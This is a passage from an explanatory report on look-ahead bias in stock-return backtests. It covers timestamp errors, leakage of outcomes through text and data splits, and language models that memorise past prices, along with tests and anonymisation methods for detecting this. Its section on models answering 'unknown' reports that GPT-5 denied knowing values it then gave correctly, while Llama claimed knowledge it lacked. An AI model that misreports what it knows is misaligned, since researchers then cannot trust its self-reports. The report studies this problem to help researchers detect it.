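Some investors have also received filings seconds before the public. Rogers, Skinner and Zechman (2017) found in *Run EDGAR Run* that subscribers to a paid SEC feed received most Form 4 filings, which report company insiders' own trades, before they appeared on the public website. An early abstract of the study, reprinted in Alpha Architect's *Run EDGAR Run* (2015), gives a median delay of 36 seconds between acceptance and public posting, with prices beginning to respond about 30 seconds before posting. This delay would invalidate a backtest that trades within seconds of a filing, but would hardly affect one that trades at the next open.

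### Errors in commercial databases

Bochkay and colleagues also checked the announcement times in I/B/E/S. The time matched the press release in about 73% of cases and was late in the rest, by a median of 26 minutes. A later paper covering 2005 to 2019, *The Roles of Data Providers and Analysts* (Bochkay, Markov and colleagues, 2022), found late times for 36% of the announcements that could be compared with two other databases. They used the earliest time from the three databases.

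The errors are much more common among announcements that appear to have come out during the trading day. Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Are analysts' recommendations informative?*, searched newswires for every such announcement by 537 companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2002 to 2007. They matched about 85% of the earnings announcements, and 83% of those had come out earlier than I/B/E/S recorded, many of them before the market opened. The share with errors fell from nearly all in 2002 to 68% in 2007. In a random sample of overnight announcements, the late times fell within the same night, so they would not have changed a return measured from close to open.

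Bradley and colleagues then showed how late times can hide a real effect. They took 305 changes in analysts' stock recommendations that I/B/E/S had recorded later than the newswire, by 2.4 hours on average. They measured the return over the 30 minutes centred on the announcement.

| Type of change | Return using I/B/E/S times | Return using newswire times |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | −0.07% | +1.83% |
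| Downgrade | −0.09% | −2.10% |

Other researchers using I/B/E/S times had concluded that analysts mostly repeat news that has already moved the price. With corrected times, the price moved when the analysts gave their opinions. A late timestamp would distort a test on company press releases in the same way. Hoechle, Schaub and Schmid, in *Time Stamp Errors and the Stock Price Reaction*, found the same pattern in daily data, where late dates make the announcement return look too small and the move before it too large. A researcher could mistake that earlier move for insider trading or a leak.

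The earnings figure in a database can contain information from after the release, even when its date is correct. I/B/E/S adjusts reported earnings to match what analysts were forecasting, and Bochkay and colleagues (2022) found that the adjusted figure became available a median of 46 minutes after the release. Until September 2009, I/B/E/S waited to see how analysts treated an unexpected gain or charge before recording the figure.

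The adjustment can turn a large earnings surprise into a small one. In 2016, Fifth Third Bank reported earnings of $0.65 per share, including $0.22 of unexpected gains, against a forecast of $0.40. I/B/E/S excluded the gains and recorded $0.43, which reduced the surprise from $0.25 to $0.03. Under the method it used before late 2009, I/B/E/S would have waited for analysts to respond, seen that most accepted $0.65, and recorded that figure. For releases from that earlier period, a simulated trader who acts on the database's surprise within minutes may therefore be using opinions that analysts published later.

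Vendors also revise their records. Acker and Duck, in *On the Reliability of I/B/E/S Earnings Announcement Dates and Forecasts*, found that many of the recorded announcement dates were not announcement dates. After they contacted the vendor, it reviewed about two million records. Corrections make a backtest more accurate, but two researchers who download the data in different years can get different results. They can trace the difference if they each keep a copy of the data and record when they downloaded it.

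### Time zones and closing prices

Some errors come from the researcher's own program. News databases often store times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead of New York in winter and four in summer. A program that subtracts five hours all year turns a 4:05 p.m. summer release into a 3:05 p.m. one. It then treats the release as daytime news and buys at that day's close, five minutes before the release came out. Bochkay and colleagues (2018) found that releases cluster between 7 and 8 a.m. and at 4 p.m., so this one-hour error would place a large group of after-close releases before the close for about eight months of the year.

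Forgetting to convert the times has the opposite effect. A 7:30 a.m. summer release appears to come out at 11:30 a.m., so the simulated trader enters hours late.

The SEC's guidance on EDGAR timestamps labels acceptance times "EST", but US federal regulations (eCFR) set the filing deadline in Eastern standard or daylight time, whichever is in effect. A programmer who takes the "EST" label literally could shift every summer filing by an hour. Comparing a few July filings with newswire times would show which reading is right. The market also closes at 1 p.m. on a few days a year, such as the day after Thanksgiving. On those days, a backtest with a fixed 4 p.m. cutoff can buy at the 1 p.m. close on news from 2 p.m.

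A related error is to use a closing price to decide on a trade and then assume the trade happens at that same price. If a trading rule uses Tuesday's closing price, for example to check whether the shares rose that day, nobody can know its result in time to buy at that price. News in the last minutes of the session causes a milder version of the problem. When a headline comes out at 3:58 p.m., the trader has two minutes to score it and place an order, and exchanges stop accepting most orders for the closing auction several minutes before 4 p.m. The backtest overstates the return by however much the price moves in those minutes.

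### When the text contains the outcome

Even when every timestamp is correct, a text can contain the price move that the model is supposed to predict. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* gives the example of a post reporting that Apple's shares "surged 5% into the close". If a model scores this post as positive and gets credit for predicting that day's rise, the backtest counts a reported result as a forecast.

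Whether this counts as look-ahead bias depends on the return window. Suppose an article at 10 a.m. on Wednesday reports that a share has jumped 6%. A trader could read it and buy at 10:05, so a backtest can fairly use the article to predict the return from then on. Using it to predict Wednesday's full-day return would be look-ahead bias, because that return includes the 6% jump.

Lopez-Lira and Tang dropped reports of price moves and repeated events. They also compared headlines about the same company on the same day, character by character, and removed a later headline if its similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.6. That comparison alone would miss a reworded headline, such as "Pump maker's profit tops estimates" after "Calder beats forecasts".

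Later articles about the same event cause a related problem. People may discuss an earnings release for two or three days, and a merger or product launch for months. These articles often describe how investors reacted. Including them can also make a drift look larger, because the backtest counts the same event several times. In Kargarzadeh and colleagues' data, the gain after earnings news halved when they kept only the first report of each story.

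When a researcher trains a model on past returns, later articles do the most damage if the researcher splits the data at random. Suppose five articles cover Calder's earnings on the same day, so all five have the same next-day return as their answer. The researcher puts a random 80% of all articles into the training set and tests on the rest. For any Calder article in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is

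1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8%

With only two articles about the event, the chance is still 80%. A flexible model can learn that articles mentioning Calder's new pump go with a 1% rise, then predict the same rise in the test without having learned to tell good news from bad.

One solution is to put all articles about an event on the same side of the split. This is necessary but not enough, because one company's news also affects others. According to the review, discussion of Intel's earnings has given clues to how shares of its competitor AMD moved days later. Articles published on the same day also share the market's overall rise or fall, which a model could learn if the researcher does not subtract it from the returns.

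Training only on earlier periods and testing on later ones also deals with these problems. The gap between the two periods should be at least as long as the return window. Without this gap, if the model learns from returns over 20 trading days and the test begins on 1 April, the returns for articles from late March depend on April's prices.

Later data can help even when no quarter appears in both the training and test sets, as the rise from 4.7% to 5.4% in Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi's results suggests. Randomly splitting overlapping articles could inflate a result much more.

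### Choosing companies and prompts with hindsight

The choice of companies can also let future information into a backtest. A list of companies that trade today leaves out those that went bankrupt or were delisted. This *survivorship bias* raises the measured profit from buying on good news, but it can lower the profit from selling short on bad news because the worst falls are missing. Bradley and colleagues excluded delisted companies by requiring complete price records for all six years. This exclusion matters little for a 30-minute return, but it would matter more for a strategy that holds shares for weeks.

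Picking companies because they are famous today is a stronger form of the same error. Many became famous because their shares rose a lot. Language models also tend to give positive scores (GPT-4's average on Lopez-Lira and Tang's headlines was 0.31), so a rule that buys on good news would hold these shares much of the time and profit from their rise whatever the news was. Comparing the rule's return with the return from holding the same shares throughout would reveal this problem.

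The third error is to adjust the prompt, the score threshold or the holding period until the results on the test period look good. Each version tried adds to the repeated testing that Harvey and Liu warn about. A lucky result is more likely to look impressive in a short test, and two widely used datasets, BigData22 and CIKM18, each cover only about one year, according to the review.

### How published studies set the cutoff

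The studies differ in where they draw the line between today's news and tomorrow's, and in the price at which they start measuring.

| Study | Which news belongs to the day | Return starts at | Could a trader earn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira and Tang, overnight news | Before 9 a.m., or after 4 p.m. the day before | That day's open | Yes, before costs |
| Lopez-Lira and Tang, news during the session | 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. | That day's close | Yes, except for the last few minutes' news |
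| Wang and colleagues, effective date | Filings accepted before the close | Previous close | No |
| Wang and colleagues, following day | Filings accepted before the previous day's close | Previous close | Nearly always |
| Wu and colleagues, trading test | Releases since the previous close | 9:45 a.m. | Yes, before costs |
| Chun He | Headlines before the open | That day's open | Yes, before costs |
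| Bisharat and Hean | None, as they use only the date | Close on the announcement date | Only after releases that came out before that close |

Lopez-Lira and Tang chose a 9 a.m. cutoff to leave half an hour to process the news before the market opens. Cutoffs of 9:15 and 9:30 gave similar results, so the results do not depend on an unrealistically fast trader. They cautiously treat news between 9:00 and 9:30 as daytime news, which the trader acts on only at the close.

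Under Wang and colleagues' rule, every filing is public before the end of its assigned day, but that day's return starts at the previous close. If EDGAR accepts a quarterly report at 3:55 p.m., nearly all of the day's return came before the filing. The effective-date correlations therefore measure agreement with the market's reaction, not a forecast.

The following-day result may also contain a slight look-ahead bias when the model receives the company's fundamentals. The researchers ranked each company's figures against those of all companies with the same filing date. That date covers filings sent until 5:30 p.m., so the ranks can include companies that filed after the market closed and the simulated trade had taken place. A few late filings would shift the ranks only slightly, but fundamentals are the input that improved the following-day forecasts. Ranking each company only against those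 that had already filed would remove this possible bias.

### A procedure for checking a backtest

1. Collect the time of each announcement from every available source, such as the newswire, a news database and the SEC. Convert all times to New York time with software that accounts for daylight saving. Use the earliest time to separate the initial reaction from the drift.
2. Record when each input became available, including the exact text that the model reads and the earnings surprise. The simulated trader can act only after the latest of these. If the model reads the 8-K, the press release's earlier time does not count.
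3. If only the date is known, start the return at the next trading day's open.
4. Leave time to score the text and place the order, then use the first price after that. Take opening and closing times from the exchange's calendar, because some days end early.
5. Compare at least 50 timestamps with the original newswire release. Check earnings announcements dated within trading hours first, since most companies report outside them and errors are concentrated there.
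6. Keep only the first report of each event, and remove texts that describe a price move inside the return window.
7. Train on earlier dates and test on later ones, with a gap at least as long as the return window. Include every company that was listed on each date, and choose the prompt and thresholds before looking at the test period.
8. Report the initial reaction and the drift separately. Then rerun the test with every entry delayed to the next open or close. If the profit nearly vanishes, as when 7% becomes 0.94% in the example above, most of it probably came from the initial reaction.

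## How do models remember outcomes, and how is it detected?

Even when a researcher matches every announcement to the right prices, training memory can still give the model the answer.

### How an outcome gets into a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the token that actually comes next in a passage more probable. Over billions of passages, the model learns to associate names, dates and events that often appear together. If many articles describe an announcement and then report that the company's shares jumped, the model becomes likely to continue a description of that announcement with the jump.

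Kodak, the photography company, is an extreme example. On 28 July 2020 it announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose about 318% the next day, and the media covered the episode for months. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan gave a headline about the loan to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a stated training cutoff of December 2023. The model's output rated the news good for the shares, with full confidence, and gave Kodak's improved prospects from the loan as the reason.

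The researchers then removed the headline and gave the model only Kodak's name, ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020. They asked whether the share price went up or down that day and allowed "unknown" as an answer. The model put a probability of 0.9999 on "up" and less than 0.00001 on each of the other two answers. Nothing in the question pointed to a rise, so the near-certainty must have come from training. The model's explanation for its good rating of the headline looks like reasoning, but it doesn't show whether that rating also came from training.

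A model can also benefit from hindsight without having read about a particular price move. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to then might call the article optimistic, while one that has also read about the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative. They advise researchers to ask whether a human analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. An analyst usually would when judging tone or risk or making a forecast, but not when copying a name, date or reported figure. A sentiment score for an old press release can therefore be affected by what the model learned in training about later events, even if the prompt never mentions a return.

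The choice of training text can also leak information about the future. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, describe a model trained on old news about companies that were still in business years later. Even if every article predates the test, the developer used later information to choose the articles.

### A small leak is enough

Gao, Jiang and Yan write a contaminated forecast as

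Forecast = μ + γ × L × ε

Here μ is the return an investor could have expected from the announcement, and ε is the rest of the return, which nobody could have predicted at the time. The *memory strength* L measures how much of the outcome for that company and day the model memorized, and the *contamination loading* γ measures how much of this memory passes into its forecasts. Both run from 0 to 1, and the forecast is uncontaminated if either is zero. The formula builds on Sarkar and Vafa's definition, under which look-ahead bias is present whenever forecasts are correlated with ε.

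Suppose Calder's release justified a forecast of +0.1% for the next session, but the shares gained 1%, so ε is 0.9%. If L is 0.5 and γ is 0.02, the forecast becomes 0.1% + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9%, or 0.109%, a difference too small to notice in a single forecast.

Over many announcements, it matters a great deal. Suppose the honest forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2% and ε has one of 3%, which is realistic for daily returns. The honest forecasts then have a correlation with returns of

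0.2 ÷ √(0.2² + 3²) = 0.07

If 1% of ε leaks into every forecast (γ × L = 0.01), the correlation becomes

(0.2² + 0.01 × 3²) ÷ (√(0.2² + 0.03²) × √(0.2² + 3²)) = 0.21

The leak triples the correlation because ε is 15 times as large as the genuine signal, so even a small fraction of ε carries a lot of information about the return.

| Share of ε that leaks | Correlation with returns | Correlation with the honest forecasts |
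|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.55 |

At a 1% leak, the contaminated forecasts are almost identical to the uncontaminated ones, so a researcher could not detect the leak by reading the model's answers. Even smaller leaks can inflate the correlations of weak forecasts. Many published forecasts of daily returns have correlations of only 0.02 or 0.03, and a 0.1% leak is enough to raise a correlation of 0.02 to 0.07.

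### Asking models what they remember

Sarkar and Vafa tested whether models use information from after the date of the text they are given. They gave Llama 2 (70B) transcripts of earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each company's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. In a second test, they asked a model to pick the winners of US House elections from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70–80% of the time in races with margins between 0.5% and 2%, which political scientists usually treat as unpredictable. Although such tests can prove that a model uses future information, a model that passes them may still do so.

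Levy's *Caution Ahead* (2025) warned that look-ahead bias may explain much of the success of commercial models in accounting and finance. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, the models' accuracy dropped to chance when Levy altered the figures in financial statements. Models that had been recognising the statements would be expected to fail this way, but models that handle numbers poorly might too.

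Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested recall more directly. They asked GPT-4o for the value of a variable, such as the S&P 500 index, on a given date between January 1990 and February 2025. They then compared its answers for dates before and after its October 2023 cutoff.

| What GPT-4o had to recall | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily closing level, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
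| Direction of the S&P 500's daily move, from those levels | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Meta's month-end share price, average error | 0.37% | 29.6% |
| Month and year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | 90.4% right | 20.7% right |

Some of the later samples are tiny (GPT-4o gave only five prices for Meta), but the break at the cutoff is too large and too consistent to be luck. The headline result matters most for announcements because it means that a model can often date an undated text and then draw on whatever it remembers about the period.

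Recall was strongest for well-known companies and recent years. But GPT-4o's average errors for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were 24% to 36%, which Lopez-Lira and colleagues attribute to older data being diluted in the training text. Stock splits probably explain much of the error. When a company splits each share into several, data providers scale down its older prices to match. All three companies have split their shares repeatedly, and GPT-4o's answers for them were far too low on average. Meta had no splits in the period, and its average error was close to zero. The errors may therefore understate how well GPT-4o remembers the prices of Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

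Including recent prices in the prompt can make a model's errors look similar whether or not it remembers the outcome. When the prompt included the index levels of the previous two days, GPT-4o's average error for the S&P 500 was 0.50% before its training cutoff and 0.64% after it. These errors are similar because an index rarely moves far in a day. But GPT-4o predicted the direction of the move correctly 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

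Embeddings also showed signs of memory, although computing them doesn't involve asking the model anything. Lopez-Lira and colleagues computed embeddings of unfinished sentences that named an economic statistic and a date but left out the value. These embeddings helped predict inflation and unemployment, even though the sentences contained no economic information beyond the date.

Telling GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 did not work. When asked whether quarterly US economic growth exceeded 2.5%, it was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters between then and its training cutoff. It was right for 40% of the few quarters after that cutoff.

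### When a model answers "unknown"

A researcher could ask the model whether it remembers an outcome and keep only the cases where it says no. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026 that covered economic statistics, Federal Reserve decisions and the month-end share prices of 50 large companies. For each fact, the model picked one of three or four values and, in a separate question, chose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value". To measure knowledge, they left out numbers a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. On the remaining facts, guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

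GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, picked the right value for 76% of these facts but claimed to know only 38% of them. For example, it said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" the correct $55.51. Among the facts it said it did not know, it was right on 75% of those from before its measured knowledge ended and 33% of those from after. Dropping the outcomes that GPT-5 says it knows would therefore leave many remembered outcomes in a backtest. Telling it to answer as if on an earlier date cut the share of facts it claimed to know from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

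Llama-3.3-70B, the model in the Kodak example, made the opposite mistake. Its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, well before its stated cutoff, but its responses still indicated knowledge of facts from as late as early 2023.

### Does the memory reach the forecast?

None of these results shows that a particular forecast used memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that forecasts for a period covered by the training text can't by themselves show whether the model remembered the outcome. A correct forecast could come from skill or from recall, and a wrong one doesn't rule out recall, because the model might be imitating what forecasters expected at the time.

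A model can also remember an outcome without using it in its predictions. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models a month's economic data and asked for market predictions, sometimes with the date and sometimes without it. If the date alone made a model more pessimistic about crisis months than about calm ones, the model was using what it knew of the period. All six 2026 models did this, and when Jia put a false date on the data, their predictions followed the false date. None of the three 2024 open models with usable results showed this effect of the date, even though one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, could recall outcomes up to its stated cutoff. This suggests that newer models are more likely to use remembered outcomes, although the task used economic data and not company news.

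Gao, Jiang and Yan developed a test for company news that compares a model's forecasts where its memory is strong with those where it is weak. Their measure of memory is the Kodak question. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researchers read off the probabilities of "up", "down" and "unknown". The first two add up to the *Lookahead Propensity* (LAP):

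LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model gives a direction for that company and day, and a LAP near 0 means it answers "unknown".

The researchers collected 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 US companies from January 2012 to December 2023. They asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each headline was good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price, and measured the return on the next trading day. They assigned news from before 4 p.m. to that day and later news to the following day. Separately, they asked the recall question about the day whose return they wanted to predict.

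The average LAP was 0.41. On about 42% of company-days the model put nearly all the probability on "unknown", and on 23% it gave a direction at least 95% probability.

Gao, Jiang and Yan first asked the model about a date without giving it a headline, subtracted P(down) from P(up), and checked whether the difference predicted returns. In the half of the sample with higher LAP, moving from no view to complete certainty of a rise went with a return 0.31 percentage points higher (t = 3.59). There was no reliable relation in the other half. Across the whole sample, a typical variation in this recall signal went with a 0.13 percentage point difference in return, about two thirds of the 0.20 for the headline scores.

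Kodak is far from typical, however. Half of the returns in the sample were below −1.0% or above +1.1%, so a model that remembered the direction of returns would have a coefficient much larger than 0.31%. If the average move was about 2%, a coefficient of 0.31% means the model was right on roughly 58% of the days when it predicted a direction, which is hardly better than guessing.

The second test asks whether this memory affects the headline scores. Taken alone, a score one step higher went with a next-day return 0.21% higher (t = 12.18). Gao, Jiang and Yan then added LAP and its product with the score:

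Next-day return = 0.141 × score + 0.024 × LAP + 0.162 × (score × LAP) + company and date averages

The last coefficient matters most, and it is clearly positive (t = 3.64). A one-step increase in the score predicts a return 0.14 percentage points higher when LAP is 0 and 0.30 points higher (0.14 + 0.16) when LAP is 1. Raising LAP by one standard deviation (0.415) adds 0.067 points to the effect of a step, about a third of the 0.21%. If the model used only the headline, there would be no obvious reason for its scores to work better on days whose outcome it could recall without the headline.

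The model's confidence in its headline rating also went with better forecasts, but controlling for it left the amplification unchanged.

The researchers repeated both tests on earnings calls, using Llama to predict a company's capital expenditure (spending on assets such as buildings and equipment) two quarters later. Across 106,994 calls from 2006 to 2020, the amplification was weaker, at 12% of the main effect per standard deviation of LAP, and only just significant (t = 2.01). Llama's answers rarely indicated recall of these outcomes, with an average LAP of 0.03. Newspapers report daily share prices far more often than quarterly spending, so this difference is consistent with LAP coming from the training text.

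### What happened after the cutoff

The strongest evidence that LAP measures memory is that it fell to almost zero after Llama's training text ended. For 2024, the first year after that cutoff, Gao, Jiang and Yan asked 7,806 recall questions about companies in the news, and LAP was below 0.0001 every time.

| | 2012–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 91,357 | 7,568 |
| Average LAP | 0.41 | 0.000007 |
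| Return per step of the score, score alone | 0.21% (t = 12.18) | 0.44% (t = 6.47) |
| Return per step where LAP is 0 | 0.14% (t = 7.55) | 0.36% (t = 3.63) |
| Extra return per step where LAP is 1 | 0.16% (t = 3.64) | No usable estimate (t = 1.06) |

The headline score still predicted returns in the right direction, and a one-step change in the score corresponded to twice as large a change in returns as before. The difference between the two estimates is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Memory of the outcomes can't explain the 2024 result, so memory is not the only source of the forecasts.

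The 2024 effect is surprisingly large. A step of 0.44% implies a gap of almost 0.9% between next-day returns after good and bad news, while Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy earned only 0.34% a day on overnight news. The paper does not explain the increase. The mix of headlines may have changed, or a few very large moves may have influenced the smaller sample. Timing errors are also possible, because the headlines come from web pages. If some after-close headlines had missing or wrong times, the measured return would include part of the initial reaction in both periods.

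After the cutoff, a one-step increase in the model's score for an earnings call predicted 0.23 points more capital expenditure relative to the company's assets, down from 0.55 before it. But the later sample covers only three quarters, and the researchers had to compare companies within industries there instead of comparing each company with itself.

### How far to trust the test

The test can detect contamination but doesn't measure how large it is. The abstract of an earlier version, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), said that the test indicated the bias's "presence and magnitude", but the June 2026 version claims only the presence. The "one third" would mean that memory accounts for a third of the forecast only if the scores were free of memory wherever LAP is 0, and if nothing except memory made them work better where LAP is high. Both conditions are doubtful.

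The second could fail because of news coverage. *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Jingyu He, 2026) points out that models remember most about large companies, crises and days of intense attention. If prices drift further after heavily covered news for some other reason, the test would wrongly count that drift as memory. Volatility is a particular concern because LAP averaged 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic caused unusually large price moves, and a correct rating is worth more when prices move more. The proof behind the test assumes that the unpredictable part of returns varies equally at every level of LAP, which is unlikely if one of the most volatile years also had the highest LAP.

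The 2024 results add to this doubt. When the model had no memory of outcomes, a one-step increase in the score predicted a 0.36% higher return, compared with 0.14% in the earlier years where LAP was 0. That difference is larger than the 0.16% attributed to memory, so something other than memory can change the predicted return by at least as much.

The drop in significance after the cutoff does not settle whether the amplification comes from memory. LAP was close to zero for every headline in 2024, so the regression had almost no variation in LAP to work with. Heavily covered news could still have had a stronger drift without the test detecting it. Jingyu He suggests first removing the part of LAP that company size, news volume and past volatility can predict. He also proposes asking the recall question with the wrong date or the wrong company, which should make the amplification disappear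 if it comes from memory.

Such checks are worthwhile because the recall signal can reflect more than remembered outcomes. In the earnings-call data, it still predicted capital expenditure after the cutoff (t = 2.98), although the model could not have read those outcomes and the probabilities involved were around one in ten million. The signal must therefore have picked up lasting differences between companies, such as how much they usually invest. In the headline data, it did not predict returns after the cutoff.

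The recall question may also misjudge whether memory affects the rating. Jingyu He notes that a model could recall an outcome from the date but not use it when rating the headline, or fail to recall it from the date but remember it when the headline gives it a cue. The findings of Qian and colleagues make both errors plausible. LAP measures whether the model commits to an answer, not whether the answer is right, and Llama-3.3-70B kept claiming knowledge for almost two years after its accuracy had fallen to chance. With a model like GPT-5, which often denies knowledge it has, many remembered outcomes could have a low LAP.

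Jingyu He's most technical objection is that the test can miss perfect memory. If a forecast equals the actual return, a forecast one point higher goes with a return one point higher, as it does when nothing has leaked, so the amplification is zero. The June version assumes this case does not occur. For numerical forecasts, the problem starts well before memory is perfect. With the 0.2% signal and 3% noise from the earlier example, the return per point of forecast rises from 1 with no leak to about 8 with a 6% leak, then falls back to 1 as memory becomes perfect.

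Scores of +1 and −1 largely avoid this problem because they can't grow with the size of the remembered move. If returns in the example follow a bell curve, one step of such a score corresponds to 0.16% with no leak, 0.51% with a 1% leak and 2.4% with perfect memory. So the objection is weak for the headline test, but it would matter for a model that forecasts the return itself.

The test also needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which open models provide but some commercial services do not. A researcher can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, though this is less precise. Jia collected 20 answers per question and found that three small models did no better than chance, with 43% to 50% of their recalled directions correct. Without a check against the actual outcomes, the fact that they gave answers would have looked like evidence of memory.

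### Other ways to look for memory

Few studies have tried to measure how much memory contributes. Chun He calibrated a model of monthly news forecasts that allows for both memory and lasting differences between companies. In the years before the cutoff, memory accounted for more than half of the predictive power that Llama 2's embeddings gained from a company's identity and earlier coverage. The share was much smaller for RoBERTa. These estimates depend on the calibration's assumptions and concern monthly news, not next-day returns.

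Another approach is to build a portfolio from the model's memory and use it as a benchmark. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) asks the model what it remembers of past currency returns, builds a portfolio from the answers, and controls for that portfolio when judging the model's forecasts. If the forecasts earn nothing beyond the benchmark, memory could explain them.

Changes to the prompt can also reveal memory. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) found that telling a model what its scores were for improved results before the training cutoff but not after it. A better understanding of the task should help in both periods, so the improvement probably came from memory. When a prompt is tuned on old data, the best-scoring version may therefore be the one that draws most on the model's memory of what happened.

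Jingyu He proposes a more direct check on the forecast itself. The researcher scores each headline twice, once as published and once without the company's name, and subtracts the second score from the first. If the difference tends to match the direction the model recalls from the date alone, the name is bringing remembered outcomes into the score.

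## Does hiding names and dates remove the bias?

If a model was trained on text reporting that Kodak's shares soared in July 2020, one remedy is to hide that the announcement came from Kodak. Removing company names, dates and other identifying details from a text before giving it to the model is called *anonymisation*. Researchers like it because they can keep using the best available model and decades of old announcements.

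### What the researcher hides, and what remains

The first row of this table is an invented sentence from Calder's results. The other rows use simplified placeholders to show what a model might read after three kinds of anonymisation.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Calder Pumps today reported third-quarter 2017 earnings of $1.10 per share, up 12%, after Houston ordered 400 FloodMaster pumps in the wake of Hurricane Harvey. |
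| Without company and product names | Blahblahblah today reported third-quarter 2017 earnings of $1.10 per share, up 12%, after Houston ordered 400 Blahblahblah pumps in the wake of Hurricane Harvey. |
| Placeholders for all names, dates and numbers | ORG_1 DATE_1 reported DATE_2 earnings of MONEY_1 per share, up PERCENT_1, after PLACE_1 ordered NUMBER_1 PRODUCT_1 pumps in the wake of EVENT_1. |
| Masked and reworded by a language model | Earnings per share at Entity_A rose number_a% in time_x, helped by a large order for its equipment from location_x after a natural disaster. |

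The second row follows Glasserman and Lin's *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023). Their program compares every stretch of a headline with the company's official name and replaces close matches with "Blahblahblah". To catch product names, it also looks up at most 20 products and services per company in Google's Knowledge Graph, a public database of facts. In one headline it removed "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the game title "Halo Infinite", which still identifies the company.

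The third row uses named-entity recognition, which labels words that refer to people, organisations, places, dates and amounts. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used a model from the spaCy software library to do this. Each company keeps the same placeholder throughout a document, so the reader can still follow who did what. The program labelled about 19% of the text of the average earnings call. *Named entity swapping* replaces the original names with other names. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) acknowledges that this somewhat distorts the meaning. The language model may also be biased about the substitute company.

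The last row shows *entity neutering*, a method by Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic. A language model masks the identifying terms, then another model tries to name the company. If it succeeds, the first model rewords the text and the second tries again. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' version, the loop stops after three rounds even if the second model can still name the company.

Even the last version reveals that an equipment maker won a large order after a disaster and that its profit rose. Real announcements are much longer and contain more clues. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) points out that a drug approval, a store count or a range of forecast earnings can be enough to identify a company.

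### Three effects at once

Hiding a company's name makes it harder for the model to recall what happened to the shares. It also removes the influence of what the model has learned about the company in general, which may interfere with how it rates the news. Glasserman and Lin call this interference *distraction*. Their example is a headline saying only that Google will announce its third-quarter 2019 earnings tomorrow, which is neither good nor bad news. A model might rate it bad because it recalls the poor results from its training data, whereas distraction might lead a model that has learned only that Google did well in 2019 to rate it good.

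The third effect is a loss of useful context. Wu, Yang and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. The layoffs suggest deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but may be a sign of disciplined cost-cutting at a profitable technology company. The two announcements can read the same after anonymisation.

Let M be what memory adds to the measured performance, D what distraction costs, and C what context adds. Anonymisation then changes performance by

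Change = D − M − C

Suppose a strategy earns 0.30% a day with the original text and 0.24% with the anonymised text. The 0.06-point fall could be due to memory alone (M = 0.06), in which case live trading would never have earned the lost profit. It could equally be due to context alone (C = 0.06), in which case the anonymised test understates the model's skill, or to a mixture such as M = 0.10, D = 0.08 and C = 0.04. Even an unchanged result doesn't rule out memory, because the effects can cancel out. The same ambiguity affects the masked quarterly reports discussed earlier, where masking removed 29% of Qwen3-32B's following-day correlation.

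Text from after the training cutoff helps isolate M, because M is zero there and the change equals D − C. If D and C were the same before and after the cutoff, subtracting the earlier change from the later one would give M. But D may well differ, because a model's general opinion of a company includes hindsight about events before the cutoff and none about events after it.

### Headlines without company names

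Glasserman and Lin ran the first test of this kind. They used GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021, with much the same question and one-day long-short strategy as Lopez-Lira and Tang. They tested two sets of headlines. The first had 129,431 headlines from the web about companies of all sizes, with a median market value of $2.6 billion. The second had 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about S&P 500 companies, with a median of $57 billion. The table shows average daily returns before costs.

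| Headlines | Original | Anonymised | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.1 bp | 31.0 bp | +5.9 bp | 0.066 |
| Reuters, January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.7 bp | 13.8 bp | +3.1 bp | 0.017 |
| Web, October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.3 bp | 11.1 bp | −5.2 bp | 0.23 |
| Reuters, October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.1 bp | 12.2 bp | +6.2 bp | 0.064 |

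(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if anonymisation made no difference. The paper's text gives 4.4 bp for the second row, but that is the difference between two standard deviations.)

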